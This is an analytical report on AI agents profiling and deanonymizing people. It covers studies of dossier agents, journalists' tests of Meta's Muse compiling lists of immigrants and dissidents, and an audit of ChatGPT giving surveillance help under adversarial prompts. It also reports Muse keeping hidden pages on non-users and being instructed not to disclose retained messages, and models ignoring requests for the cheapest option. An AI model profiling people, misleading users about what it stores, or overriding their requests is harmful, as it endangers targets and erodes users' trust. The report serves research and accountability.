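The volunteers were not a random sample of internet users. People hiding from a violent partner, or with a secret that could end their career, have good reason not to let researchers investigate them. They may also leave fewer traces than people who are relaxed about privacy, so the study may overstate what an agent would find about them. About a third of the volunteers did not complete the assessment. Some may have found their dossier too thin or inaccurate to bother rating, which would make the average rating too high, but others may have stopped because it upset them.

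The rating of 8.2 is also an overall impression and does not mean that 82% of the claims were true. A participant who has read about a secret relationship may forgive a wrong graduation date. Participants can't always check what a dossier contains about other people, such as a cousin's address or a former partner's job.

### The agent against professional investigators

Lermen and colleagues had suggested in February that their agent did in minutes what could take a person hours, but they did not hire anyone to try. In the new study, participants estimated how long a person would need to produce a similar dossier. Their median answer was 30 hours, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. At the investigators' average rate of $72 an hour, 30 hours would cost about $2,200.

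This is weak evidence, because most people don't know how long an investigation takes. The time also depends heavily on how much the client wants to know. In *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), another study of profiling agents, human experts spent an average of 18 minutes on each person. The agent was nearly as precise as the experts and covered much more.

Paleka and colleagues therefore ran a direct comparison. They hired three professional investigators and wrote 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, on topics such as their families, relationships and homes. The investigators could use their normal tools, including paid databases and AI services. They spent about four hours on each investigation, at an average cost of $284, and answered 55% of the questions correctly.

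The agent reached the same score for $16, about an eighteenth of the price. When the researchers let it spend an average of $70, it answered 78% correctly. It also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could.

The comparison is fairer than most because both sides investigated the same people and answered the same questions. If one volunteer had an unusually revealing family website, the investigators could find it too. But with only seven volunteers, each accounts for about a seventh of the questions, so replacing one with someone who avoids the internet could move both scores by several points. Three investigators are also too few to represent a profession in which skill and specialisms vary a lot.

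The rules probably handicapped the investigators more than the agent. As Antipov notes, the investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or use records that exist only offline. A private detective trying to find out where someone lives might ask a former neighbour or follow the person home from work. The test measures only work done at a computer, which is the only part of the job the agent can do.

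The investigators also stopped after about four hours. With more time they might have reached 78% as well, although ten more hours each would have raised the cost to about $1,000 per person. The agent's price also excludes the cost of building such an agent, which an attacker would have to do first. 爱范儿 reports that Paleka and colleagues have not released theirs, to prevent misuse.

These limits make the figure of 18 uncertain, but the agent would be much cheaper than human investigators even if the figure were far off. At four hours per person, investigating 10,000 people would take human investigators 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person, and cost $2.8 million. At $16 per person, the agent would cost $160,000, and many copies could run at the same time. Even if the agent needed five times as much money to match a good investigator, the total would be $800,000,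 and nobody would have to find and train investigators. A stalker or a suspicious landlord who would never pay for four hours of a detective's time could easily be willing to spend $16.

### False claims in a mostly true dossier

About 97% of participants found at least one error in their dossier. The researchers also had the claims in 20 people's dossiers checked closely. About 3% of those claims were false, according to Antipov, and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted.

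These figures are compatible. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others, a dossier with *n* claims has a 0.97ⁿ chance of containing no errors. For 115 claims, that chance is 3%, so 97% of such dossiers would contain at least one error. A dossier of 12,800 words could easily contain more than 115 claims.

One error can lead to others. In one case, the agent found a Facebook account that a family had created for its cat and thought it belonged to the participant's sister. Any fact the agent drew from that account would also have been wrong.

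One dossier mistook a cat for a sister, an error unlikely to hurt anyone. But another wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating their achievements, which the participant said could destroy a career. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements assessed could do serious harm. If that rate and the 3% error rate held generally, a dossier with 200 claims would contain about six false ones, and five such dossiers would together contain about four false claims that could do serious harm.

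These falsehoods are more dangerous because the rest is accurate. Suppose an employer orders a dossier on a job applicant and checks a few details. The degree, previous jobs and home town are all correct. When the employer then reads a false claim that the applicant left one of those jobs after a dispute over missing money, there is no obvious reason to doubt it. The agent tends to be most accurate on the facts that are easiest to check, so a spot check makes the whole dossier look more reliable than it is.

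The volunteers could point out the mistakes because the researchers showed them their dossiers. An ordinary target would probably never see theirs, and a job applicant might learn only that they had been rejected. A human investigator can make the same mistakes, but is unlikely to make them about thousands of people in a month.

Paleka and colleagues also tested whether planting false information about one volunteer would mislead the agent. This is one of several defences that involve changing what people publish.

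### Participants' views on refusal

The researchers asked participants whether AI assistants should profile people. According to 爱范儿, 42% thought assistants should usually refuse and 14% thought they should usually help. The remaining 44% took neither position.

These respondents had just read a long report about their own lives, which may have made them less tolerant of profiling than the general public, but they had all been comfortable enough with the idea to volunteer. Even in this group, support for refusing fell short of a majority, perhaps because people can think of good reasons to look someone up. For example, a tenant may want to check that a landlord is genuine, or a journalist may be investigating an official who would prefer to be left alone.

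Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a serious form of misuse, and to test new models for this ability before release, as they already do for cyberattacks. Testing would be fairly easy, since their study provides a method. Deciding when a model should refuse is harder. A request for someone's current address may come from an old friend or from a person they moved to get away from, who can also claim to be an old friend.

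## Tests of deployed assistants asked to profile other people

Paleka and colleagues have not released their dossier agent, and building one takes money and skill. A stalker or a suspicious employer is more likely to try an assistant that is already on their phone. Companies give these assistants rules and safeguards meant to prevent misuse, so laboratory results don't show what an ordinary user would get. Two tests in 2026 examined that more directly. Journalists asked Meta's assistant to find people, and researchers asked ChatGPT to explain how surveillance is done.

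### Hunterbrook's test of Muse

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp. It can send emails, book travel, fill in forms and shop for its user. At first Meta offered it only to adults in the US, through its own app or WhatsApp (Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), is dated 8 September, and a press-release service reposted it two days later. Meta had also released AI models called Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark earlier in the year (Schenck, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, 2026). The similar names and the repost probably explain why some reports give other launch dates.

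Within about three weeks of the launch, journalists at the news outlet Hunterbrook had tested whether Muse would find people for them. Antipov reports that they spent two days asking it for members of particular groups, including:

- undocumented immigrants
- transgender teachers at public schools
- election workers
- Iranian dissidents
- agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency
- serving US Navy sailors, and military families about to move
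- women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them

They also asked for supporters of Israel and of Palestine, people who had taken part in protests, and music accounts connected with particular gangs.

Muse returned between 10 and 100 accounts per request. It drew on posts, comments, replies, profile descriptions, short videos, discussion threads, and the current and former usernames of accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It sometimes added web search results and gave a person's full name or employer.

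The attacks in the earlier experiments started from an account or a name, but Hunterbrook's journalists gave Muse only a trait, and it returned a list of people. A person who has never attracted attention could end up on such a list because of one comment.

Some people on the lists may have been included by mistake. Antipov gives no accuracy figure, and one would be hard to establish because few people on a list of undocumented immigrants would confirm their status to a reporter. Someone who campaigns for immigrants, or has an undocumented husband, might write the same sort of posts as an undocumented immigrant. If 20 accounts on a list of 100 were wrong, the people behind them would face the same risks as the other 80.

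The journalists separately tested whether Muse could identify the owners of obscure and pseudonymous accounts. In one case it named a person whose identity news reports had withheld for fear of persecution. In another it linked several pseudonymous accounts to one owner. It also matched a private Instagram profile to a real person using the username and information from the open web. Making a profile private hides the posts but not the username, which may be enough to identify the owner.

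These are individual successes, and Antipov doesn't say how many attempts failed. They show that Muse could identify some people, but not how often it would succeed with a randomly chosen account.

#### Access to Meta's own platforms

Any assistant with a search engine can look for people on the open web. Searching Facebook and Instagram posts is much harder for other companies' assistants, because Meta doesn't offer a general search interface for outside programs. Hunterbrook considered Muse's access to these posts especially significant.

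This is plausible. Many people use their real name on Facebook and a pseudonym on Instagram, so one company's platforms may hold both the account an attacker wants to identify and the profile that names its owner. Former usernames could be particularly useful, because someone who changed a username to leave an old identity behind may have assumed that nobody would connect the two. Except perhaps for those old usernames, other people could also have seen the clues Antipov lists, so Muse's advantage was mostly that it could search through them.

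#### Muse's safeguards

Muse sometimes refused to list members of a group because of the risk of profiling or harassment, but it did so inconsistently. It also suggested further ways to look for them.

Muse's other safeguards protect its users rather than the people they ask it to profile. Each user's copy runs on a separate virtual machine, which keeps that user's data apart from everyone else's. A second agent, Sentinel, monitors Muse's internet access and is supposed to ask the user's permission before sensitive actions. This may stop Muse from doing something the user doesn't want, but it doesn't help a teacher on one of the lists, because the user wanted the list.

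#### How far to trust the test

Hunterbrook is both a news outlet and an investment firm. It makes money from its reporting through trading and litigation, according to the wiki article *Hunterbrook*. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Short the stock, print the story* accuses it of betting that a company's shares will fall and timing its stories to match. Hunterbrook could profit from a damaging story about Meta, whether or not it did so here. Antipov's account relies on Hunterbrook's findings and includes no reply from Meta, so a repeat of the test by someone without a financial interest would be valuable.

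Even if every detail is right, two days of requests by journalists can show only that the product did these things at the time. Meta's records could show how many of Muse's users make such requests, but probably not whether anyone has been harmed as a result, since Meta doesn't see what a user does with a list.

### An audit of ChatGPT's advice

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT would help someone plan or build surveillance. The study used 110 requests in seven categories, based on earlier research into AI risks and on reports of real surveillance systems. Half of the requests were in plain language, and the rest used known techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.

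Each request went to ChatGPT's free public website in a new, logged-out session. The tests ran from March to May 2026, with the final set of requests in May. The website didn't show which version of the model was answering, so the results are hard to reproduce.

One person read all the answers and judged whether each gave substantive help with the surveillance task. An answer that declined and offered only general remarks counted as no help. This person also recorded whether each answer mentioned legal or ethical concerns, whether it suggested a lawful or more private alternative, and whether a refusal still included harmful material such as code.

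ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 adversarial ones (73%). The two sets asked for different things, so the gap doesn't measure how well the adversarial techniques work. The counts below follow from the percentages that the study reports for each category:

| Category | Requests | Substantive help | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of surveillance combined | 12 | 11 | 92% |
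| Infrastructure, such as camera networks | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Targeting individuals | 17 | 12 | 71% |
| Inferring private attributes | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| Writing surveillance code | 17 | 11 | 65% |
| Automated surveillance workflows | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 8 | 44% |

The figure for targeting individuals, 70.6% before rounding, is the share of requests for which ChatGPT gave substantive guidance (12 of 17). The tasks included profiling a person from a name and city, working out a home address from location tags, and identifying the owner of an anonymous account. The study didn't test whether following the guidance would lead to the right person. The 17 requests include both plain and adversarial ones, and a single different answer would have moved the figure by about six percentage points.

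The percentages also do not estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain developed the requests by trial and error, built the adversarial ones around techniques that had worked in a pilot, and acknowledges that another set of requests would have produced different rates. Hussain also ran each request only once, apart from retrying the plain ones that failed, although a model may answer the same request differently the next time.

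#### Refusals that still help

Some answers fell into what Hussain calls a grey zone, where the model gives full guidance and adds an ethical disclaimer. For example, ChatGPT answered a plain request about sorting large numbers of people by their politics by describing which features of their writing to measure and what kind of model to train, then said that it "can't provide a runnable script". Someone who can program, or who has another AI system that can, would have lost little by not getting the script.

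Another answer was a specification for a product that would secretly profile employees, including how likely each was to resign or make a formal complaint. It included notes on complying with privacy law, but these would do little to reassure Ines Falk if her hospital used such a product.

In other cases ChatGPT refused at first and then helped. For example, it declined to explain how to identify and suppress political dissidents, then described how a surveillance system would combine camera footage, phone records and social media to identify a protest's organisers. Four answers included both a refusal and code for a narrower version of the task, which Hussain still considered harmful.

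This makes refusals difficult to count automatically. The study also scored the answers with two existing programs, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and both gave low scores to all four refusals that came with code. A company relying on such scores could conclude that its model had refused when it had given the user something useful. On the full set, HarmBench scored 61.5% of answers as doing what the request asked, fairly close to the human reader's 66.4%, so the larger problem is with the small number of answers that mix refusal with help.

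Human scoring also requires judgment, and only one person scored the answers for the main results. Two AI models also judged the answers and agreed with that person between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time, depending on the model and its instructions. This suggests that the scoring was reasonably consistent, although one of the models, Claude, had also helped write the requests.

#### How much the advice adds

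An answer counted as help didn't necessarily make anyone more dangerous. Some of the requests could have come from people with ordinary jobs, such as planning a transport authority's camera network or detecting when a haulage company's drivers are falling asleep. SocialHarmBench, a larger benchmark, excluded requests that could plausibly be innocent, but Hussain deliberately included some because real surveillance systems use the same technology.

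Hussain also accepts that much of the information was probably already available in manuals and forums, but argues that ChatGPT collects it, adapts it to the user's situation and answers follow-up questions, which would help a beginner more than an experienced surveillance engineer. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, so it can't show how much difference ChatGPT made.

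The results for Muse are more worrying because it gave Hunterbrook's journalists the accounts themselves, while a person who gets advice from ChatGPT still has to do the search or find an agent that will. But the ChatGPT study describes its method and scoring in much more detail, so its narrower result is easier to assess.

### Company rules and what they prevent

Antipov notes that Meta's terms for its AI services forbid using them to violate people's privacy or carry out surveillance. Many of Hunterbrook's requests look like attempts to do this, and Muse still answered a number of them. Such terms give the company grounds to close an account, but to block an answer, it must also train the model to refuse or add a filter.

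In February 2025, OpenAI enforced its rules by banning accounts that it attributed to China. The users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media for human-rights protests and was meant to pass what it found to the Chinese authorities. Hussain cites the case as evidence that companies can disrupt this kind of misuse, but notes that OpenAI said little about whether its automated filters played a part. Unlike the two tests, the case involved real users, but one case can't show how common such misuse is.

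Governments can also be customers, and a contract may then set the limits on use. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the US Department of War, for example, restricts mass domestic surveillance and autonomous targeting. OpenAI planned to enforce these restrictions partly by running its models only in the cloud, which gives it more control than handing over a copy would.

Meta's terms apply to a person who asks Muse for a list of dissidents, while OpenAI's contract concerns an institution that might monitor a whole population. A ban on mass surveillance wouldn't obviously cover someone trying to find a former partner. Hussain points out that the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, but may not apply to a chatbot that explains how to build a system for those uses.

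### Why refusing is difficult

Refusing every question about a real person would block tenants and journalists as well as stalkers, and a model could not verify the reasons users gave for asking.

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests to find a particular person, and 100 come from people who intend harm. If it refused 90 of those 100 and only 5% of the others, its accuracy would be impressive, but 495 of its 585 refusals would still go to people with harmless reasons. The ten harmful requesters it missed would get their answer, and the 90 it refused could try a different product. If the company loosened the rule to refuse fewer harmless requests, the assistant would also help more people who intend harm.

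A company could restrict what its assistant's answers may contain instead of having it guess why the user wants them. For example, the assistant might never compile lists of private individuals by immigration status or health, or give out a private person's current address. These rules would have covered several of the Hunterbrook journalists' requests. They would also block some legitimate work, because a reporter who wants to interview women about ordering abortion pills would look for the same posts as someone who wants to report those women to the police. That loss seems acceptable for lists of this kind, since the reporter can still find interviewees in ways that let the women decide whether to come forward, such as through a clinic or a public appeal.

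A rule about what an assistant may answer works less well when the task is split into questions that each look harmless. For example, someone might ask which hospitals in a city have a children's ward, which clubs there welcome retired greyhounds, and which local bakers have a twin sister. Together, the answers might identify Ines Falk, but an assistant that sees only one of the questions has no reason to refuse it.

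Hussain sees a related failure in ChatGPT's 92% rate on requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, and concludes that the model did not recognise how harmless capabilities become risky together. But each of those requests put the whole combination in a single message, and some stated their purpose openly, such as one about a non-democratic government using AI to weaken a protest movement. ChatGPT may have answered that request because a human-rights researcher might ask a similar question about how repression works. Each request had its own session, so the study didn't test whether the model would notice a harmful purpose emerging over a longer conversation.

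Refusal also depends on the assistant receiving a request it can recognise as risky. In the experiments by Ko and colleagues, agents sometimes identified people while answering a harmless question about data. A Muse user says he asked the assistant to sell a keyboard and it gave the buyer his home address, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users*. The buyer came to collect the keyboard but left without it, because Muse hadn't told the user that anyone was coming.

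## Records of commercial profiling, including by assistants of their own users

The company that runs an assistant gets facts about its users from the users themselves, whereas in the tests so far someone searched for facts about another person. The company holds users' sign-up details, their chat history, and whatever the assistant reads in a mailbox or calendar they have connected. Many assistants also keep memories, which are notes about the user that carry over between conversations. From this, the assistant or the company can infer things the user never mentioned, such as income or an illness.

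A false name on an account hides little. Suppose Ines Falk signs up as saltmarsh_owl with a new email address. If she pays for a subscription, her bank card shows her legal name. If the company asks for a phone number, her phone contract may identify her. The company may also recognise her laptop from an older account in her own name, though this is weaker evidence because her brother could have used the same laptop. Even if she avoids all of these, she may paste in a job application with her name at the top.

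AI companies still store chats held in private modes, but for a shorter time. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) examined company documents on the privacy settings of 30 AI products from 18 companies. According to these documents, Anthropic keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days, Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours, and Perplexity keeps its incognito threads for 24 hours. The study did not test whether the settings work as described.

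### What assistants remember and forget

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested some of these settings. They invented two people, each with about 83 personal facts, and gave the facts unusual values so an assistant could not easily guess them. During June and July 2026 they held 732 multi-turn sessions each with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot.

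In the ordinary version of the test, the invented users mentioned the facts while asking for help with everyday tasks and never asked the assistant to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat history but left the memories. They checked the list of memories that the assistant shows its user, asked what it remembered, and asked about each fact separately. They counted a fact as stored if any of these checks revealed it. They then deleted the memories too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

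| Assistant | Facts stored | Facts in the visible list | Answers revealing the fact, memories kept | Answers revealing the fact, memories deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 35% | 27% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 26% | 13% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 25% | 24% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 10% | 1% |

(Replika's 59% and 26% follow from the published averages. The last two columns cover direct questions about single facts.)

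ChatGPT stored all the financial facts and life events, and 91% of the health facts. Claude stored the fewest facts overall but also kept all the financial ones. On average, the assistants stored 49% of the facts, by Jarin and colleagues' broader definition of storage, and showed the user 21%, less than half of what they had kept. The gap of about 20% that Jarin and colleagues report compares the visible list only with the answers to direct questions.

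The researchers also say complete deletion substantially reduces what the assistants reveal. That holds for Gemini and Claude, but ChatGPT's rate fell by only about a quarter and Copilot's hardly changed. After deletion, ChatGPT still mentioned one invented user's ulcerative colitis, drug use and estrangement from their parents.

Delayed deletion may explain some of this. OpenAI allows itself 30 days to remove deleted chats, according to Kochar and colleagues, so a test after 48 hours can't show what remains after two months. The audit also used only two invented people and only free accounts. It can detect only what an assistant repeats, so Gemini's 0% does not prove that Google erased anything.

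Users can also add to an assistant's memory by accident. In another version of the test, they pasted in an email or notes containing a word like "remember", then asked for help with the text. Copilot stored 65% of the facts, up from 40%. Claude, which had stored no identifiers before, stored half of them, including phone numbers and legal names. Replika stored less than before.

Memories can then leave the assistant. Jarin and colleagues tried prompts that led Gemini to email an outside recipient, and 71% of the remembered facts appeared in at least one email, although nobody had mentioned them in that conversation. These facts included a home address and a miscarriage. The other assistants did not send emails by themselves during the tests, so the tests don't show how they would behave once they can.

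### Muse's pages about other people

Unlike the invented users, who revealed only their own secrets, real people also tell assistants about their sisters, bosses and former partners. Meta's Muse, the agent that journalists used to find strangers, organizes this information by person.

TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes Muse's instructions. Every hour, Muse updates pages on its user and on people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read, whether or not they use Muse. The pages record how the user met each person, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. Muse also looks for goals the user hasn't stated and for the kinds of prompt that work on that user. One example in the instructions is a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 PM.

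The evidence for these instructions is good. Users can open the files themselves, Meta did not dispute TIME's findings, and Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) summarises a WIRED report of the same hourly updates. But the instructions alone can't show how full or accurate the pages are.

Meta told TIME that Muse remembers what matters to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share", to be helpful. But the user makes that choice. If Ines Falk's brother connects a mailbox containing ten years of her messages, she has no setting to change and may never learn that the page exists. Krištopaitytė (2026) raises the same concern about friends and relatives in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*.

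Meta says it does not share the data with its advertising system or with other people's copies of Muse. If so, the pages on Ines in her brother's copy and a colleague's copy stay separate, and Meta has no single file on her. Muse does send general lessons to Meta after removing names and other identifying details. Meta also promises encryption that would mean the company itself could not access the data, but it had not introduced this when TIME published its report in October.

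Users can tell Muse to forget something, but the message in which they said it may stay in the chat, and Muse is instructed not to point this out. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that users stay in control, and with its privacy message, which, according to *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026), the company has put at the centre of the product.

On 23 November 2026 Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multi-state investigation into Meta's Muse AI agent. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that his office has demanded documents on how Meta uses Muse data, on the pages about people in users' lives, and on use by minors. Meta has 30 days to respond, until late December. Knudsen has not named the other states.

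The investigation follows reports that Muse read emails and texts without permission and exposed bank balances through shared chat links, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*. These are still allegations, and states issue this kind of demand before deciding whether to sue. The inquiry rests on consumer-protection law, which applies more easily to a customer whose bank balance was exposed than to a customer's sister who never used the product.

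### What an assistant does with what it knows

The usual defence of all this storage is that it makes the assistant more useful. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) examines whether that is true when assistants recommend purchases. Thirteen models chose from the same 200 flights, 200 health insurance plans and 200 graduate programmes for 32 invented users, half of them wealthy and half short of money, who all made the same requests. Each model recommended five options. Prices were fixed, so only the models' recommendations could differ.

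Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users than to poor ones in every category that gave usable results. The table shows how much more expensive the average recommendation was for wealthy users.

| Model | Flights | Flights, user asks for the cheapest | Insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $20 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $208 | $217 |
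| GPT-5 | $107 | $21 | $191 |

Where the user expressed no wish about price, the gap may reflect good service. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that wealthier travellers might want the better seat, and the models pointed poorer students towards fully funded programmes. But prices rose more for wealthy users than they fell for poorer ones. Giving a model information about the user, rather than none, raised the average flight price by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poorer ones. For insurance, the average price rose by $172 for wealthy users and fell by $14 for poorer ones.

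The middle column is more serious, because a request for the cheapest flight leaves little to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested flights averaging $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. The gap nearly disappeared for the other two models, so the finding that agents override users' requests depends heavily on one model, which is now old. The figures are also averages over five suggestions, and a user who asked for the cheapest flight might take the cheapest of the five. For most models, a maximum price in dollars worked better than the word "cheapest".

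Hiding personal facts helped only when those facts were financial. When GPT-5.5 could not see users' employment, its insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month, apparently because it relied more on the remaining information. Models that could read only the user's emails still inferred wealth, although the gap for flights was about a third as large.

Stored memories also affect what people read. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) had six models answer questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from fixed search results, varying only a short note about the user. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited, which is roughly what such a user would want. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources carrying misinformation or conspiracy claims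 by 6.3 points, which the user had not requested. Hagar ran the models in an open test system, so commercial assistants may respond to such notes differently.

Remembering less about users can also make an assistant less useful. Kochar and colleagues built eight small demonstration systems to test whether stricter privacy controls are feasible. A travel planner produced the same itinerary without saving the trip to a profile, and a writing assistant polished an email just as well without recording the sentences its user had deleted. But an assistant that kept nothing between sessions could not consider that its user was a vegetarian on a tight budget when that user later asked about restaurants.

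So the case for personalization is good when users know what the assistant has stored and would expect it to use that information, as with the vegetarian. The case is much weaker for using an income the assistant inferred from a pension statement, and it hardly applies to the pages on Ines Falk, who gets nothing in return.

### Advertising based on chats

The models in the shopping experiment earned nothing from more expensive flights, but companies that sell adverts or take a share of sales have a reason to use the information their assistants hold about users. Their positions on doing so differ.

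Meta has used conversations with its AI features to target adverts since 16 December 2025, according to *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025) by Proton, which sells a competing assistant. When Meta announced the change, it said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics this way. Muse, Meta's separate personal agent, carries no adverts, but Meta is looking for revenue from commerce, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). An agent that has data on its user's income and earns money from purchases would have the conflict of interest that was missing from the experiment.

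OpenAI chooses which adverts to show in ChatGPT itself, so advertisers don't receive users' conversations or memories. But Kochar and colleagues explain that advertisers can put an OpenAI script on their own websites that reports page views and purchases to OpenAI. Observations of one browser suggest that a cookie could let OpenAI connect those visits to a ChatGPT account, or to a device if the visitor has not signed in. OpenAI might then link a person's shopping to the ChatGPT account they use under a false name.

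Google places adverts around the AI answers in its search engine. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for adverts in the Gemini app.

Kochar and colleagues found a way to opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising in 14 of 29 products, and a way to refuse human review of conversations in 6 of 30. The 15 products where they found no advertising opt-out may not need one, since some products may not sell or share data. Companies documented the default for only 40% of all the settings, so users often can't tell what happens if they leave a setting alone.

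### Data brokers and people-search services

Most companies that want to know about a stranger have no chat history to consult, and buy the information from data brokers.

Brokers often identify people through their phones. Each phone has an advertising identifier, a code that apps can read and send to advertising companies along with details such as location. The code contains no name, but a broker can link it to one. Suppose Ines Falk logs in to a shop's app with her email address, and the app sends the email address and the code to a broker. If the broker already has that email address in a marketing list with her name and street, it can attach her name to everything that other apps have reported under the same code.

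Companies often scramble, or "hash", the email address first and describe the result as anonymous. But the same address always produces the same string of characters, so two companies that both hash their lists can still match them. Without any email address, a broker can look at where the phone is at night. The studies of phone records found that a few places and times are usually enough to single someone out.

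People-search services sell similar records to the public. For a small fee, a customer can look up a name and get past addresses, phone numbers and likely relatives. Many services also return a name for a phone number or email address, so an attacker can identify the owner of a pseudonymous account that has ever displayed either one. The records are often out of date or mix up people with the same name. American law forbids landlords and employers from using such reports for screening unless the seller meets the accuracy rules for credit agencies, but a service can't easily tell how a customer uses a report.

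Other firms sell monitoring as a service. Outlit, for example, assigns AI agents to watch a business's customers. The business already knows who its customers are, so it doesn't need to deanonymize them, but the agents let it study more of them. An account manager might read every message from the ten largest customers, while an agent could do this for all of them.

### When data count as anonymous in the EU

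Much of this trade depends on the claim that data filed under a code instead of a name do not identify a person. The GDPR treats data as anonymous, and does not apply to them, if nobody has "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person.

The Court of Justice applied an earlier version of the test in *Breyer* (2016), which concerned German government websites that stored their visitors' IP addresses. The websites' operators did not know the visitors' names, but internet providers did, and after a cyberattack the operators could have obtained the names through the authorities. The Court held that the addresses could therefore be personal data even in the operators' hands. It would have decided otherwise if identifying visitors had been illegal or had required disproportionate effort.

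*EDPS v SRB* (2025) dealt with the opposite situation, in which an organisation removes names before sharing data. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name and kept the key. The Court held that an opinion is personal data about the person who holds it, but that coded comments can be personal data for the sender and not for a recipient who cannot identify the writers. The sender still had to tell the writers who would receive their comments, because that duty arises when it collects them.

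In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this approach into the GDPR. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for a company that lacked the means to identify anyone from it, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026 the EU's privacy regulators urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition, arguing that it went further than the Court had and would narrow the protection.

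Cheap linkage weakens the assumption, behind both the ruling and the proposal, that a recipient without the key may have no practical way to find the names. That can be true of a table of codes and amounts, but written comments contain details about their writers. Suppose a consultancy receives 5,000 coded comments. Paleka and colleagues hired investigators at $72 an hour. At that rate, an hour's research on each comment would cost $360,000, which a court might well call disproportionate. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per person for their agent's searches, and at that price the whole set would cost between $5,000 and $20,000.

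A low price doesn't make every writer identifiable. The agent identified only a quarter of the people on a Reddit careers forum, and two sentences about a bank's shares would usually reveal less than their posts did. Some comments in a set might therefore be personal data while others are not, and a company could not tell which from the price alone. But it could run an agent on a sample before sending the data out and, since it holds the key to the codes, check every name the agent returned.

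## Records of government surveillance and unmasking

A government that wants to know who runs an account can order a company to hand over the name, buy data that leads to it, or infer it from the person's posts. Language models have made inference much easier. But in nearly all the attempts documented in US court files for 2025 and 2026, officials sent a demand to a company, which requires no AI.

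A company's records are also more reliable than an inference. An inference could confuse saltmarsh_owl with another night nurse who has a greyhound, but if she registered with an email address, her forum can look it up. If the forum has only her IP address, officials can ask her internet provider which customer was using it.

### Administrative subpoenas

On 2 September 2025, several Instagram accounts shared a video that named a Border Patrol agent involved in raids around Los Angeles. Within two days, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees the Border Patrol, sent Meta a subpoena for the names, email addresses and phone numbers behind six accounts. According to The Intercept's *The Feds Want to Unmask Instagram Accounts That Identified Immigration Agents*, the developer behind one account gave interviews under his own name, but other accounts were anonymous. DHS withdrew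 the subpoena that November after a court challenge, according to ACLU NorCal's *DHS Withdraws Subpoena Seeking to Unmask Instagram Users*.

An administrative subpoena is a demand for records that an agency issues without asking a judge. A company that ignores one faces no penalty unless the agency goes to court and wins. The agency needs a statute that allows the demand. In the Los Angeles case, DHS cited an immigration enforcement statute, although the subpoena described a criminal investigation into officer safety. In other cases, DHS has used a customs law. EFF sued in April 2026 for records of these subpoenas, complaining that DHS had never published its legal basis for using customs law this way.

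EFF obtained records showing that Meta privately told ICE the agency lacked "statutory authorization" for its demand about the Pennsylvania account Montco Community Watch. Meta still told the account's owners that it would comply unless they went to court within ten days. They found lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and the government withdrew the subpoenas in January 2026. Someone who couldn't find a lawyer in time might have lost their anonymity to a demand that Meta considered unauthorised.

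EFF has also compiled a list of such cases from news reports and court files. Counting each subpoena separately, the outcomes by late August 2026 were:

| Outcome | Subpoenas | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Government withdrew it | 10 | The Los Angeles and Pennsylvania accounts; a retired man who emailed criticism to a prosecutor |
| Government replaced it with a grand jury subpoena | 2 | A Reddit user and an X user who posted about ICE officers |
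| Company disclosed data | 3 | Google, on a foreign student who had attended a protest; PayPal, on a racial justice group; T-Mobile, on a journalist and others |
| User or company objected, no outcome listed | 2 | Ten YouTube accounts, including news programmes |

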